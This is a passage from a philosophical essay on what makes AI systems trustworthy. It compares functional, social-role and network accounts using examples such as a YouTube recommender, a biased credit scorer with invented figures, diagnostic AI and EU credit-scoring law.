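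A viewer can't give the recommender a guide's duties by treating it as a guide, just as hungry colleagues can't oblige a man to bring them sandwiches. The gang member owed the widow something because he had encouraged her to think of him as a friend. The viewer's complaint would be more than disappointment only if the recommender occupied the role of a guide and that role carried duties independent of what the company built the system to do.

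## A biased credit scorer and obligations drawn from social roles

Nyrup thinks AI systems take on duties from the roles they fill, whatever their makers built them to do. He supports this partly with a second counterexample to the functional account, an AI that scores how likely loan applicants are to repay. Unlike the recommender, a credit scorer has what Carter calls a representational function, because its job is to predict something correctly. Simion and Kelp therefore couldn't avoid the counterexample by counting only representational functions.

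### Two models for one lender

Lenders use credit scorers to reduce defaults. Nyrup argues that a scorer stays in use as long as it is accurate overall, even if it is much less accurate for a small group. Poor data can cause this bias, for instance when records leave out part of the population or reflect past injustice. But it can also arise when the data are complete and correct. A system that learns to make as few mistakes as possible may do best by fitting the majority closely and treating a minority's different pattern as noise. Nyrup adds that, under some conditions, any change that makes the system more accurate for the minority makes it less accurate overall.

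Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them from recent immigrants. Model A gives a lot of weight to the length of applicants' credit histories. This works for most people, but many recent immigrants with short histories would still repay. Model B gives more weight to on-time rent payments, which works far better for the immigrants and slightly worse for everyone else. For simplicity, assume that every mistake is a refusal of someone who would have repaid.

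| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, 9,500 other applicants | 8,740 (92%) | 8,550 (90%) |
| Correct decisions, 500 recent immigrants | 300 (60%) | 425 (85%) |
| Correct decisions, all 10,000 | 9,040 (90.4%) | 8,975 (89.75%) |
| Recent immigrants wrongly refused | 200 | 75 |

A lender that knew which applicants were recent immigrants could use model B for them and model A for everyone else, and get 9,165 decisions right. The conflict arises only if the lender can't tell the groups apart or isn't allowed to treat them differently. In that case it will probably choose model A, which brings in 65 more good customers. If lenders have been choosing this way for years, overall accuracy helps explain why credit scorers still exist, but accuracy for recent immigrants may not. The designers may also have wanted only overall accuracy. If so, the functional account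 makes model A slightly more trustworthy than model B, even though model A wrongly refuses two in five of the immigrants.

Simion and Kelp have a better reply here than they had for the recommender. Their account measures trustworthiness to do a particular task, phi, and that task could be scoring recent immigrants, which model A does badly. An immigrant could truthfully say that model A isn't trustworthy to score people like her. A viewer of conspiracy videos had no such complaint because the recommender was doing its job, while a scorer fails at its job when it refuses a good customer.

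But this works only if the scorer has an obligation concerning recent immigrants in particular. On the functional account, whether it does depends on whether accuracy about them helps keep scorers in use. Such accuracy might help if they make up 5% of applicants, but surely not if they are five applicants in 10,000.

The reply also misses what is unfair about model A. Imagine a model C that makes 960 mistakes, as model A does, but spreads them evenly, so that it wrongly refuses 48 of the 500 immigrants instead of 200. Someone could defend model A against model B by pointing out that model B turns away 65 more people who would have repaid. They couldn't defend it against model C that way, because model C is just as accurate overall, and it is plainly fairer. Yet a lender who cares only about the total number of mistakes has no reason to prefer model C, and a norm of overall accuracy doesn't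 provide one.

### The official lists

Most official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI include fairness. The European Commission's expert group lists seven requirements, one of which combines fairness with diversity and non-discrimination. The other six are human control, technical robustness and safety, privacy and good data handling, transparency, accountability, and benefit to society and the environment.

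Simion and Kelp worry that a list of requirements like this may fit only the familiar cases its writers had in mind. People might then rely on an unusual system that meets every requirement but isn't trustworthy, or reject a trustworthy one that fails a requirement. Simion and Kelp also suspect that such lists describe AI that is merely reliable. That objection is hard to sustain for the fairness requirement, which gives a reason not to call Model A trustworthy even though it is reliable by the lender's standards.

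Simion and Kelp's explanation is that a property belongs on the list when it helps an AI meet its functional obligations. This works well for some of the seven properties. Technical robustness belongs because a scorer that crashes, or that fraudsters can easily fool, predicts badly. Good data governance belongs insofar as wrong records lead to wrong scores. But the explanation gives no reason to require fairness of model A, since making it fairer could make it worse at its function. Simion and Kelp could accept this result, because they say only that AIs should be just "insofar as" this is part of functioning properly. Their account would then explain why fairness sometimes belongs on the list, but would not require it of a system that decides who gets a mortgage.

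An obligation to be transparent is harder for Simion and Kelp to account for than it first appears. They use credit scorers as their example of AI that plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender rejected their mortgage application in order to improve their score. People do need this, but an etiological function depends on what has kept a thing in existence, and lenders decide whether to keep a scorer. Credit scoring models have been in use for decades, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Until March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculated its scores from about 250 pieces of data, which applicants could hardly have followed. If a scorer can stay in use for years without being understandable to the people it scores, its history doesn't obviously give it an obligation to be understandable.

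*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains the lists more simply, as expressions of what a society demands of its technology. People in the society choose principles to reduce various risks, and contracts then set out what a particular system has to satisfy. Different systems need different degrees of accuracy and fairness, even within one society. This view explains why fairness is on the European list without appealing to what keeps scorers in use. But it would also make model A trustworthy in a society that made no demands on behalf of immigrants.

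There may be no single principle behind the lists. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four competing worldviews. Some people see trust as something to measure, for example, while others see it as a social contract or focus mainly on power. If all of them helped to write a list, it might well include both robustness and fairness for unrelated reasons. Simion and Kelp could then stop trying to explain the whole list, but they would lose one of the main advantages they claim for their account.

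### Credit scoring under EU law

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except when firms use them to detect financial fraud, as the industry federation Leaseurope explains. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, the duties are unchanged and include risk management, data governance, human oversight and accuracy.

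Banks will also have to tell applicants that they use such a system. Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności* adds that applicants may be entitled to a clear explanation of the system's part in an unfavourable decision. The bank wouldn't have to disclose the model's code, but telling applicants only that they failed to meet "internal criteria" might not be enough.

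Other rules apply before 2027. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based entirely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can be such a decision when the lender gives it a decisive role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a person to review an automated assessment. It also protects them against discrimination on grounds such as citizenship, residence, sex or race, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026), though lenders must still check that borrowers can repay. Model A wrongly refuses recent immigrants five times as often as other applicants, so a lender using it might have to justify that difference.

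These duties fall on the firms that make and use the scorers, so they don't show that a scorer has obligations of its own. But they can affect why a scorer stays in use. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced its roughly 250 pieces of data with 12 criteria and a points system that people can work through themselves. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* links the reform to transparency concerns that had grown after the Court's rulings. If the new score stays in use partly because people can understand it, being understandable may become part of its etiological function.

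Simion and Kelp could use this to defend their claim that credit scorers should be explainable, but it reverses their explanation of the lists. They wanted functions to explain why transparency is required, whereas here the requirement helps explain the function. People deciding what to put on a list can't consult a function that the scorer will acquire only after they decide.

### Roles in a social practice

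On Nyrup's view, which he calls modest anthropocentrism, an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in the social practices it takes part in. Those norms have to account for any changes the AI may bring to the practice.

He takes the idea of a social practice from the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger. In *Social Justice, Culture, and Law* (2022), she defines social practices as patterns of learned behaviour through which members of a group coordinate in producing, sharing out and managing resources. A resource is anything people take to have value, positive or negative. People in a practice respond to the resource and to each other, and they interpret both through shared meanings. Food is her standard example. In *Practice Theory as a Tool for Critical Social Theory* (2023), she points out that grasshoppers are a treat in some places and not food in others, and that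 what people count as food affects what farmers produce, which in turn affects what people learn to like.

A practice doesn't need written rules, and the people in it can improvise. It differs from a mere regularity because people learn it from one another. It also creates roles with benefits and burdens, and people don't always choose their roles. A woman may end up looking after an elderly parent because her family and neighbours assume a daughter will. This helps answer the earlier worry that a machine can't acquire a role's duties because nothing can acquire them without agreeing to them. If people can have duties they never agreed to, the fact that a credit scorer never agreed to any doesn't show that it has none.

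Haslanger's account doesn't cover machines as it stands. She counts wolves, whales and perhaps even insects as social, but her definition is about how living beings coordinate. Nyrup separately adds two ways an AI can take part in a practice. It can perform a task that works the same way as a meaningful action in that practice, or it can contribute to participants' actions. A system that diagnoses cancer by itself takes part in the first way, and one that only advises a doctor takes part in the second. Nyrup's definition of a practice also mentions holding each other accountable, which Haslanger's 2022 definition doesn't. That addition matters for trustworthiness because people who coordinate don't necessarily owe each other anything.

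The view is modest because it gives AI systems obligations like those of people without requiring consciousness or moral responsibility. Nyrup doesn't expect a machine to have all the duties of whoever did the job before. An AI usually supports a judge or a physician, who still makes the final decision. Even an AI that completely replaces someone lacks empathy and can't take responsibility, so people should develop new forms of oversight to compensate.

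### When a diagnostic system has to explain

Medical diagnosis is Nyrup's main example. Telling someone that a biopsy came back positive is a diagnosis only if the right kind of person does so in the right setting, so a stranger on a bus who says the same words hasn't made a diagnosis. Once a statement counts as a diagnosis, the person making it needs adequate evidence, and the patient may become entitled to treatment or time off work.

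Diagnosis also helps patients run their own lives. A patient who understands what is wrong, what probably caused it and what may happen next can give informed consent to treatment and make plans. If an AI system finds tumours but can't explain them, a doctor who understands the case can explain them instead. But if doctors depend on the system so heavily that they lose this understanding, nobody can give patients the explanation they need. Nyrup concludes that the system then has an obligation to provide it.

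Nyrup's account is more convincing than Simion and Kelp's view that patients would understand too little for explanations to matter much. Patients already make decisions using simplified explanations from doctors. A system could also stay just as accurate while making the whole practice worse, by leaving doctors less able to do their part. Nyrup's account identifies this problem, which is easy to overlook when judging the machine alone.

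It is less clear why the machine should bear the new duty. A hospital could instead require doctors to keep reading some scans themselves to maintain their skills. If the system can't produce explanations, this would help patients more than giving it an obligation it can't meet. Nyrup says that the norms that should govern a practice are, as a first approximation, those that best allow it to achieve its social function. By that test, it may sometimes be better to change the doctors' duties than the AI's. His example therefore also has to assume that explanation by the system is the best remedy available. Where it is, his conclusion seems reasonable.

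### Applying the view to the credit scorer

Nyrup doesn't apply his account to the credit scorer, though it is one of the cases that led him to develop the account. A loan officer's role plausibly includes judging applicants on their own records, giving reasons for a refusal and reconsidering mistakes. A scorer that takes over judging applicants would acquire at least some duty to judge them on relevant evidence. If the bank then dismissed the officers who could explain its decisions, the scorer might also have to provide reasons, as the diagnostic system might.

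Fairness between groups is harder to derive. If the social function of lending is to make money for lenders, model A serves it best. Lending also has wider functions, some of which the law already recognises. The revised Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to check that people can repay, partly to keep them from getting too deeply into debt. Even if the social function of lending is to give credit to people who can afford it, model A serves it better than model B, because it approves 65 more people who would repay.

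The problem remains when we look at the whole practice, because a practice can also succeed on average while serving a minority badly. To condemn model A, Nyrup needs a norm about how lending distributes its benefits, such as a requirement that no group bear far more than its share of the mistakes. Perhaps such a norm should govern lending, but it isn't simply a means of getting credit to as many suitable people as possible.

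### Unjust practices and the recommender

Kelp and Simion object that Nyrup's proposal handles YouTube's recommender no better than theirs does. They take the recommender's social function to be recommending watchable content, and it might do that perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. This objection depends on how they describe the practice of recommending. People who recommend things to each other usually accept some responsibility for whether the suggestion is good for the other person. Someone who tells a friend to watch a three-hour film about aliens and the pyramids, knowing it's nonsense, has given her a bad recommendation even if she can't stop watching. If the recommender has taken over this sort of role, it may have inherited a norm against misleading people.

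Nyrup needs some way to decide which human role a machine has taken over, and YouTube's recommender resembles several. If its role is closest to that of a television scheduler, who has to keep the audience from changing channel, it may have inherited a norm in favour of holding attention. It was similarly unclear under the functional account whether to classify the flawed detector as a cancer detector or as a member of its own model line.

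A more serious difficulty, which Nyrup raises himself, is that some practices exist to serve unjust ends. He follows Haslanger in thinking that many practices work partly to exploit people who are already badly off, and he would find it deeply unsatisfactory to call an AI trustworthy for supporting such a practice. Suppose that lenders in a city have long refused loans to people from one district to keep them out of the others. A credit scorer that continues these refusals does exactly what its role requires.

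Nyrup tentatively proposes defining social practices so that they have to be good in some way, either because people in them coordinate in ways that benefit everyone or because the practices allow people to hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that what goes on around YouTube's recommender might then not be a social practice. If so, the recommender would have no role in one and no obligations from that role, so nobody could call it untrustworthy for failing to meet them.

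This reply is strongest against the version that requires a benefit to everyone, because few real activities could meet that requirement. The accountability version might still include the recommender if users could challenge what it does and get the company to respond. But under both versions, the city's lending system wouldn't count as a practice, because it benefits only some people and gives the excluded no way to complain. Oddly, a thoroughly racist bank's scorer would then escape criticism because the lending was so unjust, while a slightly unfair bank's scorer could still be untrustworthy.

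Haslanger's own use of the concept avoids this. She wants to understand why unjust arrangements last even when the people in them object to injustice, so she has to be able to call those arrangements practices. Her examples include industrial animal farming and households that leave most caregiving to women. She traces the problem to the shared meanings that hold such a practice together, which may hide what is valuable or lead people to distribute it unfairly. Nyrup would do better to keep this broad definition and say that a practice can have norms it ought not to have. His formula already allows this, since it refers to the norms that *should* govern a role.

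### Factory robots

Kelp and Simion consider a similar revision, in which moral norms govern social practices and bind the AI systems that take part in them. They accept that this might make the recommender untrustworthy, but they think it would give moral duties to far too many things, since many artefacts and natural objects take part in social practices without being subject to moral norms. This objection is fair because a thing can satisfy Nyrup's second condition merely by contributing to what people do. A kettle, for example, contributes to the practice of serving tea, though nobody thinks it has moral duties.

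He could answer that only human-like roles bring such duties, and boiling water isn't a human role. Kelp and Simion anticipate this reply and point to manufacturing, where machines now do much of the work people used to do. They find it implausible that a robot on a production line is subject to moral norms because a human once did its job.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because roles differ in what they require. A person who tightens bolts has to tighten them properly and avoid injuring anyone nearby, but otherwise makes few decisions about other people, so a robot that takes over the work would inherit few duties towards them. A loan officer, by contrast, decides whether strangers can buy a home. Nyrup can say that the robot and the credit scorer both take on the norms of their roles while admitting that the robot's norms are almost entirely technical.

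Suppose a machine replaces the inspector who checks the brakes on new cars. Its makers wanted to avoid delays, so it passes faulty brakes whenever the line is running late. It seems natural to call this machine untrustworthy, and to explain why by saying what a brake inspector is for, without first investigating what has kept inspection machines on the market. Simion and Kelp can probably reach the same verdict, since inspection has a long history of catching faults. But the example suggests that taking over a human job can change what a machine ought to do, even in a factory.

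The word "moral" may still seem too strong for such norms. The bolt-tightening robot does nothing morally wrong by leaving a bolt loose. If Nyrup claims only that the robot falls short of the standards for its role, Kelp and Simion have little to object to. They have a stronger case if he claims that the standards bind the robot as morality binds a person.

### Whether "should" brings morality in

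The "should" in Nyrup's formula can be understood in two ways. It may mean that certain norms would best help the practice achieve its function. In this sense a burglar should wear gloves, and saying so doesn't imply approval of burglary. Or it may mean that people have good reason, all things considered, to want those norms to govern the practice, in which case moral reasons count.

The first meaning doesn't involve morality, because the norms that come with roles and undertakings needn't be moral. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) makes the same point about commitments, which typically create obligations that aren't "necessarily morally-laden". Nyrup's proposal is then quite close to the functional account, except that the relevant function belongs to the practice instead of the machine. He describes it as in the spirit of Simion and Kelp's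 framework, since they think that social practices have etiological functions too.

But this meaning brings back the problem of the gang member. A gang has roles, shared meanings and money to divide, so it is a practice in Haslanger's sense. The norms that best serve its purposes require members to kill when the boss orders it. An AI that chose the gang's victims efficiently would meet its obligations and count as trustworthy, and so would the scorer that keeps one district's residents out of the rest of the city. Model A also remains a problem, because lending can achieve its function on average while being unfair to recent immigrants.

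The second meaning avoids these results. Nobody has good reason, all things considered, to want the gang's norms to govern anything, and the norms that ought to govern lending plausibly include some protection for minorities. Nyrup seems to be moving toward this meaning when he says he would ultimately want his account to include more substantive moral commitments. On his first approximation, "should" doesn't commit him to morality, but his account needs that commitment to handle the unfair credit scorer.

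Haslanger would probably welcome this. She argues that a theorist who leaves out oppression has already taken a moral stand. She is responding to the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who wants social theory to avoid strong moral judgments. But her argument is about how to study societies, and one could accept it and still use "trustworthy" in a sense that involves no moral judgment, as people do when they call a gang member trustworthy.

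A moralised version still needs social practices, because they help to determine what morality requires of whom. This is so even if morality forbids treating immigrants unfairly and one could apply that norm directly to the scorer. A doctor who learns that a patient is ill should usually keep it private, while a food inspector who learns that a kitchen is infested should usually make it public. Neither duty follows from a general rule about secrets, and a machine that took over one of these jobs would need the standards for that job.

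Simion and Kelp could agree with all of this as an account of how people should lend money, diagnose illness and inspect kitchens. They would add that the moral norms apply to the bank, the hospital and the inspectorate, and that a scorer's trustworthiness is a separate matter.

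## Whether moral norms bind a machine or only the people who run it

Suppose two nurseries have identical records, except that one gives each child a sticker at the end of the week. Kelp and Simion think parents may reasonably prefer the nursery with the stickers, although it is no more trustworthy than the other. Now suppose both nurseries comply perfectly with childcare law and differ only in that one serves more fruit for dessert. Kelp and Simion agree that the nursery with more fruit is more trustworthy. They explain that nurseries have to meet moral and social norms as well as laws, including a norm of giving children very healthy meals.

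Moral norms can therefore affect how trustworthy a nursery is. Yet in the same article Kelp and Simion hold that moral norms don't affect how trustworthy YouTube's recommender is. They find it implausible that such norms apply to artefacts, but they don't explain why they apply to a nursery.

### Good acts beyond duty

The nurseries are part of a reply to Choi about supererogation, which means doing good beyond what duty requires. Choi imagines two devices with equally strong dispositions to navigate vehicles. Device A has an obligation to navigate, while device B navigates without one. Choi thinks device B is at least as trustworthy as device A, and probably more so. On the functional account, device B isn't trustworthy to navigate, because it has no obligation to meet.

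Kelp and Simion answer that philosophers disagree about whether good acts ever go beyond duty. Some say that the acts people admire as going beyond duty are really duties. Others think people have an obligation to do them, but that it makes no sense to enforce it, or that people are excused or permitted not to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on supererogation, which Kelp and Simion cite, calls this the most common view. Only a third group holds that there is no obligation at all. If either of the first two groups is right, someone who tends to do extra good is more disposed to meet her obligations, so she counts as more trustworthy, as Choi wanted. Kelp and Simion dislike the third view because they want to keep principles such as "we ought to promote value".

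They treat the extra fruit as something the nursery ought to provide anyway, and the sticker as a real extra that makes no difference to trustworthiness. They doubt that anyone would still think a nursery more trustworthy if it gave each child one apple too many.

This works well enough for nurseries, but it is hard to extend to machines. Choi imagines an AI with general intelligence that interacts with its surroundings and acquires a new function that benefits people in need. Nobody designed the AI for this function, and the function plays no part in the history of the AI's type, so on the functional account the AI has no obligation to help. If Kelp and Simion said that it ought to help anyway, as they say about the fruit, they would be giving a machine a moral obligation, so they have to treat the help like a sticker.

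That seems wrong when the help is substantial. A recommender might accidentally learn in training to steer viewers away from false medical advice without reducing watch time. Parents would have at least as much reason to value this as to value fruit. But on the functional account, this behavior wouldn't make the recommender any more trustworthy.

### What a nursery has that a recommender lacks

The most obvious difference between a nursery and a recommender is that people run the nursery. Neither can feel guilty, but the nursery's cook can understand why children shouldn't have cake every day, and parents can blame her if she serves it anyway. If moral norms apply only where somebody can be morally responsible, they apply to the nursery through its staff but not to the recommender.

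In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a machine can be morally accountable, and so open to moral evaluation, without being morally responsible. An accountable agent is the source of moral good or evil, and a responsible one also deserves praise or blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, can save someone's life without being morally responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so, for instance by learning. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no intentions or feelings. When an artificial agent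 does harm, they think the fitting response is to modify, disconnect or delete it rather than blame it.

YouTube's recommender seems to qualify as an agent in this sense, since it responds to viewers, picks videos on its own and learns from what people watch. The view doesn't extend moral standards to every machine, since a kettle doesn't qualify. But an agent can cause harm without breaching an obligation. If a dog bites a child, its owner should muzzle it, but that doesn't imply the dog had a duty not to bite. Floridi and Sanders come closer to a norm when they propose judging an agent by whether its observable behaviour stays within a threshold. By that test, a recommender that kept misleading people could fall short of a moral standard even though nobody could sensibly resent it.

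Kelp and Simion say that a heart has obligations, which makes it hard for them to insist on responsibility here. If something without a mind can have obligations that come from its function, the recommender's lack of a mind can't by itself show that it has no other obligations. They would have to add that moral norms are special in requiring an agent who can understand them. That may well be true of moral duties, but it is less obviously true of all moral standards.

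Another possible difference is responsiveness to reasons. A cook who learns that a child has diabetes can change the menu because of it, including in ways that nobody anticipated. The recommender responds only to the signals its engineers gave it. Since 2019 YouTube has demoted some "borderline" videos, so in a limited sense its system does respond to the fact that a video is misleading. But it would demote videos about beekeeping in the same way if the engineers had given them that label, whereas a cook who was told that honey was dangerous would want to know why.

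This difference is real, but it comes in degrees. A more capable system might work out by itself that a video was harmful and stop recommending it. If moral norms apply to a system because it responds to reasons, they might apply to that system and not to YouTube's. Kelp and Simion would then have to drop their general claim about AI and look at each system's abilities. Oddly, a company could also free its recommender from moral standards by making it less perceptive.

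Nyrup relies on membership of a social practice, but that wouldn't distinguish a machine that recommends things from one that looks after children, since people do both for each other.

Perhaps the nursery should be compared with YouTube the company rather than with the recommender, because a nursery is an organisation. The recommender is more like something inside the nursery, such as an oven. Nobody thinks an oven is untrustworthy because the staff use it to bake too many cakes. The comparison with an oven would be less convincing if the nursery used a program to choose the meals. Suppose the program learns to minimise leftovers by serving cake, which children finish, instead of vegetables, which they leave. Parents could complain that the nursery shouldn't have used this program. They could also say that the program can't be trusted to feed children, which would explain why using it was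 wrong.

### The engineered navigator and the idle GPS

A nursery might have moral obligations while a machine has only those that come from its functions. But Choi doubts that functions create obligations at all. In his example, a bioengineer created a woman to navigate vehicles, and she survives through her skill at it, but she has no obligation to navigate. Kelp and Simion reply that a thing has to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so an idle GPS breaches no obligation.

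This explains when the obligation applies, but Choi wanted to know why there is one. The woman can also be in normal conditions, awake and healthy in a car with a good map and a driver waiting for directions. If she has made no agreement with him, she can get out, saying she would rather be a gardener. According to Kelp and Simion, a GPS that went silent in the same car would breach an obligation. The conditions are the same for both, so they can't explain why only the GPS has an obligation.

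Kelp and Simion suggest a better answer when they say in passing that "what ought to be the case" is that things fulfil their functions in the right conditions. This is different from saying what someone ought to do. A letter ought to arrive at the right address, but there is nothing the letter ought to do. If it goes astray, something that ought to be the case isn't, and perhaps a postal worker failed to do something she ought to have done.

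On this reading, an obligation that comes from a function is a standard for how the thing should be. A silent GPS falls short of that standard, but we needn't suppose that it has neglected a duty. The woman who leaves the car hasn't neglected one either, and Kelp and Simion no longer have to say that she has. Choi considers using virtue ethics to give machines something closer to a duty. On one version of virtue ethics, people ought to exercise their core capacities because that is how they live well, so a GPS might have to navigate to flourish. But he points out that Simion and Kelp can't accept this, because they doubt that AIs can have virtues.

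But if the obligations that come from a function are only standards for how things ought to be, moral standards can take the same form. It ought to be the case that a system choosing videos for millions of people doesn't mislead them. The system can fall short of that standard without a mind, just as a heart can fail to pump blood without one. So if Kelp and Simion rely on standards that don't require an agent, they can't exclude moral standards on the grounds that the recommender isn't an agent.

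Kelp and Simion could reply that a moral standard like this applies to the world rather than to the recommender. It ought to be the case that nobody drowns in a flood, but rain that causes a flood isn't defective rain. A GPS is different because the standard it fails to meet is a standard for GPSs. The distinction is reasonable, but some moral standards also apply to particular kinds of thing. A playground ought to be safe for children, and an unsafe one is a bad playground even if its owner built it only to impress visitors and it succeeds. They would presumably trace this standard to the history of playgrounds. But parents would have been right to say the same about the first playground, before playgrounds had a history.

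The distinction between what ought to be and what someone ought to do supports part of Kelp and Simion's position. Only people, or organisations made up of people, have a duty to prevent the harm. But the recommender may still fail a standard that matters to whether people should trust it.

### Norms about using the recommender

Kelp and Simion have a fallback position that accepts much of what troubles their critics. They say that moral norms govern whether and how people should use AI systems, and whether to modify them. On their view, YouTube's promotion of conspiracy theories through its recommender is a reason to use the recommender with caution, stop using it or change how it works. But they insist that this has no bearing on how trustworthy the recommender is.

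This is often the right way to think about tools. A good set of lock picks opens almost any lock, so it should be kept away from burglars, but that doesn't make the picks themselves untrustworthy. The fallback also directs moral demands to people who can act on them. YouTube's executives can decide to give up some watch time for accuracy, and they can be held accountable if they don't.

But one could say the same about the nurseries. Moral norms might apply to which nursery parents choose and what the owners serve without affecting how trustworthy the nursery is. But Kelp and Simion think the nursery with more fruit is a better choice partly because it is more trustworthy. So they need to explain why a moral norm about fruit affects trustworthiness while a moral norm about misleading viewers affects only how an AI should be used.

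The fallback also lumps together very different reasons for not using something. Suppose a recommender uses a lot of electricity and often leads viewers to believe false things. A viewer might reasonably use it less for either reason. The false beliefs matter because the viewer follows its recommendations, whereas the electricity would matter just as much to someone who never followed them but couldn't turn the feature off. Only the false beliefs seem to make the recommender less trustworthy, but on Kelp and Simion's view neither problem does.

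This matters because Simion and Kelp began by saying that we need to know what makes an AI trustworthy if we expect people to trust it. If the recommendations are misleading, that is highly relevant to a viewer deciding whether to follow them. Simion and Kelp can agree that he shouldn't rely on the system to inform him. But then his most useful advice comes from the norms about use, and all he learns from the verdict that the system is trustworthy is that it will keep him watching.

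The recommender also has two sorts of user, since YouTube uses it to hold people's attention and viewers use it to find something to watch. "Use it with caution" is helpful advice for viewers but inadequate for YouTube, which is unlikely to be misled by its own recommendations. YouTube's reason to change the system is that other people rely on it. The fallback is correct about who has to act, but the reason for acting comes from the relationship between the system and its viewers, which Nyrup thought an account of trustworthiness should cover.

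### Trusting the network

Another way to keep moral demands on people is to look beyond the machine for trustworthiness. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that nothing can be trustworthy without goodwill, which current AI lacks. But she thinks there can be trustworthy AI today if the term covers a whole network of the technology, its designers, the companies that run it and the surrounding social and legal institutions. This requires reliable technology and trustworthy people.

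In *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI*, a talk at a Hong Kong seminar, Song (2024) sets three requirements for trustworthy AI. The technology must consistently fulfil commitments, designers and companies must do so out of goodwill, and society must have well-established systems for using AI. This places Song between Ryan, who would speak only of reliable AI, and Simion and Kelp, who drop the goodwill requirement so that a machine can qualify as trustworthy by itself.

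It has become fairly common to treat AI as part of a network that includes people. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, describes AI as embedded in a network of actors "from programmers to platform gatekeepers". Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, start from a tension in European regulation, which refers to trustworthy AI even though, in law, an instrument can't have trust. They extend trust to artefacts by analogy but attribute trustworthiness to a network in which people still play a fundamental role.

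On Song's account, a critic can condemn a video platform without identifying any duty that its recommender breached. Three invented platforms illustrate this. The first two have the same recommender and show the same videos, including many about conspiracies.

| Platform | Holds attention reliably? | People who run it | Recommender, on the functional account | Whole network, on Song's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
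| Cynical | Yes | Know that viewers are misled and want the advertising money | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Well-meaning | Yes | Want to serve viewers and haven't noticed the problem | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
| Incompetent | No | Want to serve viewers | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |

If the question is about the cynical platform, Song's verdict is more convincing than the functional account's. Viewers who discovered what the executives knew would have good reason to withdraw their trust. Her account also explains why the complaint should go to the executives.

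The well-meaning platform is a harder case. Its viewers see the same videos as the cynical platform's viewers and form the same false beliefs, but the network qualifies because the staff mean well and the recommender does its job. Song could deny that the recommender is reliable because a reliable one wouldn't mislead people, but then she has to say what it should be reliable at. If it only has to do what its designers built it to do, it passes. If it has to meet commitments of its own, as the wording of her talk suggests, she needs to explain where a machine gets them. Simion and Kelp used the flawed cancer detector to raise the same difficulty for extending Hawley's view to machines.

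She could instead say that goodwill includes trying to find out what one's product does to people. A nursery that never checked whether its food made children ill wouldn't be trustworthy, however fond its staff were of the children. This seems right, and it would mean that the well-meaning platform wasn't trustworthy if its staff had been careless, but not if they had looked carefully and missed the problem.

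### Betrayal

Song also argues that the functional account implies that an AI can betray us, which Song thinks is an unwelcome result. If anything that people can properly trust can also betray them, then so can a trustworthy AI.

Kelp and Simion's main objection to this argument is that misleading evidence can make it impermissible to trust something that is trustworthy. This is true, but it doesn't help them much. They want people to trust AI that diagnoses cancer, so they need trust in AI to be possible and at least sometimes permissible.

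Their other reply is to accept that an AI can betray us. In their view, trust involves a normative expectation, and a machine's functions give people a basis for one, so they don't find this conclusion counterintuitive.

However, a disappointed normative expectation isn't always a betrayal. In another context, Choi supposes that rich people ought to give some of their wealth to the poor because it is the right thing to do, not because the poor have a right to it. A rich man who gives nothing fails in his obligation, but the poor can't properly feel betrayed, since he didn't owe them the money. Choi uses the example to argue that betrayal is a bad guide to which obligations matter for trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion had relied on betrayal in this way when they said that Ann, who usually buys coffee at the local shop, doesn't betray anyone by going elsewhere, because she has no obligation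 to buy it there.

The example also shows that Kelp and Simion's reply leaves out a feature of betrayal, which seems to require an obligation owed to the person who is let down. It is hard to see who would be owed an obligation that comes from a recommender's function. That function is to keep people watching, so if the recommender suddenly became boring, it would fail to do what it should, but its viewers would hardly be the ones it had wronged.

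Kelp and Simion could give up the connection between trust and betrayal, and they offer an argument for doing so. The official motto of the United States is "In God we trust". On a common conception, God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, so there is no risk that God will betray anyone. If people can still trust God, trust doesn't require vulnerability to betrayal.

The argument shows that trust doesn't require a real chance of betrayal. But God couldn't betray people because God is too good to do so, and a believer can think of God as having made promises and being certain to keep them. A toaster can't betray anyone because it is the wrong sort of thing to make or break a promise. Alberto Giubilini stresses this difference when he argues that trust and distrust both involve attitudes that are fitting only toward human beings, so tools can be more or less reliable but not more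 or less trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion add that Song faces the same problem, since on her view people can trust a network, and so a network can betray them. They think betrayal by a network is just as plausible as betrayal by an AI, but it seems rather more plausible. People who say that a church or a bank betrayed them usually have in mind promises and decisions that people made on its behalf. If YouTube had quietly abandoned the policy on borderline content that it announced in 2019, a parent who had relied on the announcement could have felt betrayed by the company, but it would have been odd for her to feel betrayed by the recommender, since the promise came from the company.

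Song's argument runs into difficulty because her networks are much larger than a company. They include regulators and other institutions, which may never have dealt with the parent and have no common policy. It makes sense to say that YouTube betrayed the parent, but not that YouTube, its programmers and the law of the land together did. The most plausible betrayers are the organisations within a network, not the network as a whole.

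### Unjust networks with sound parts

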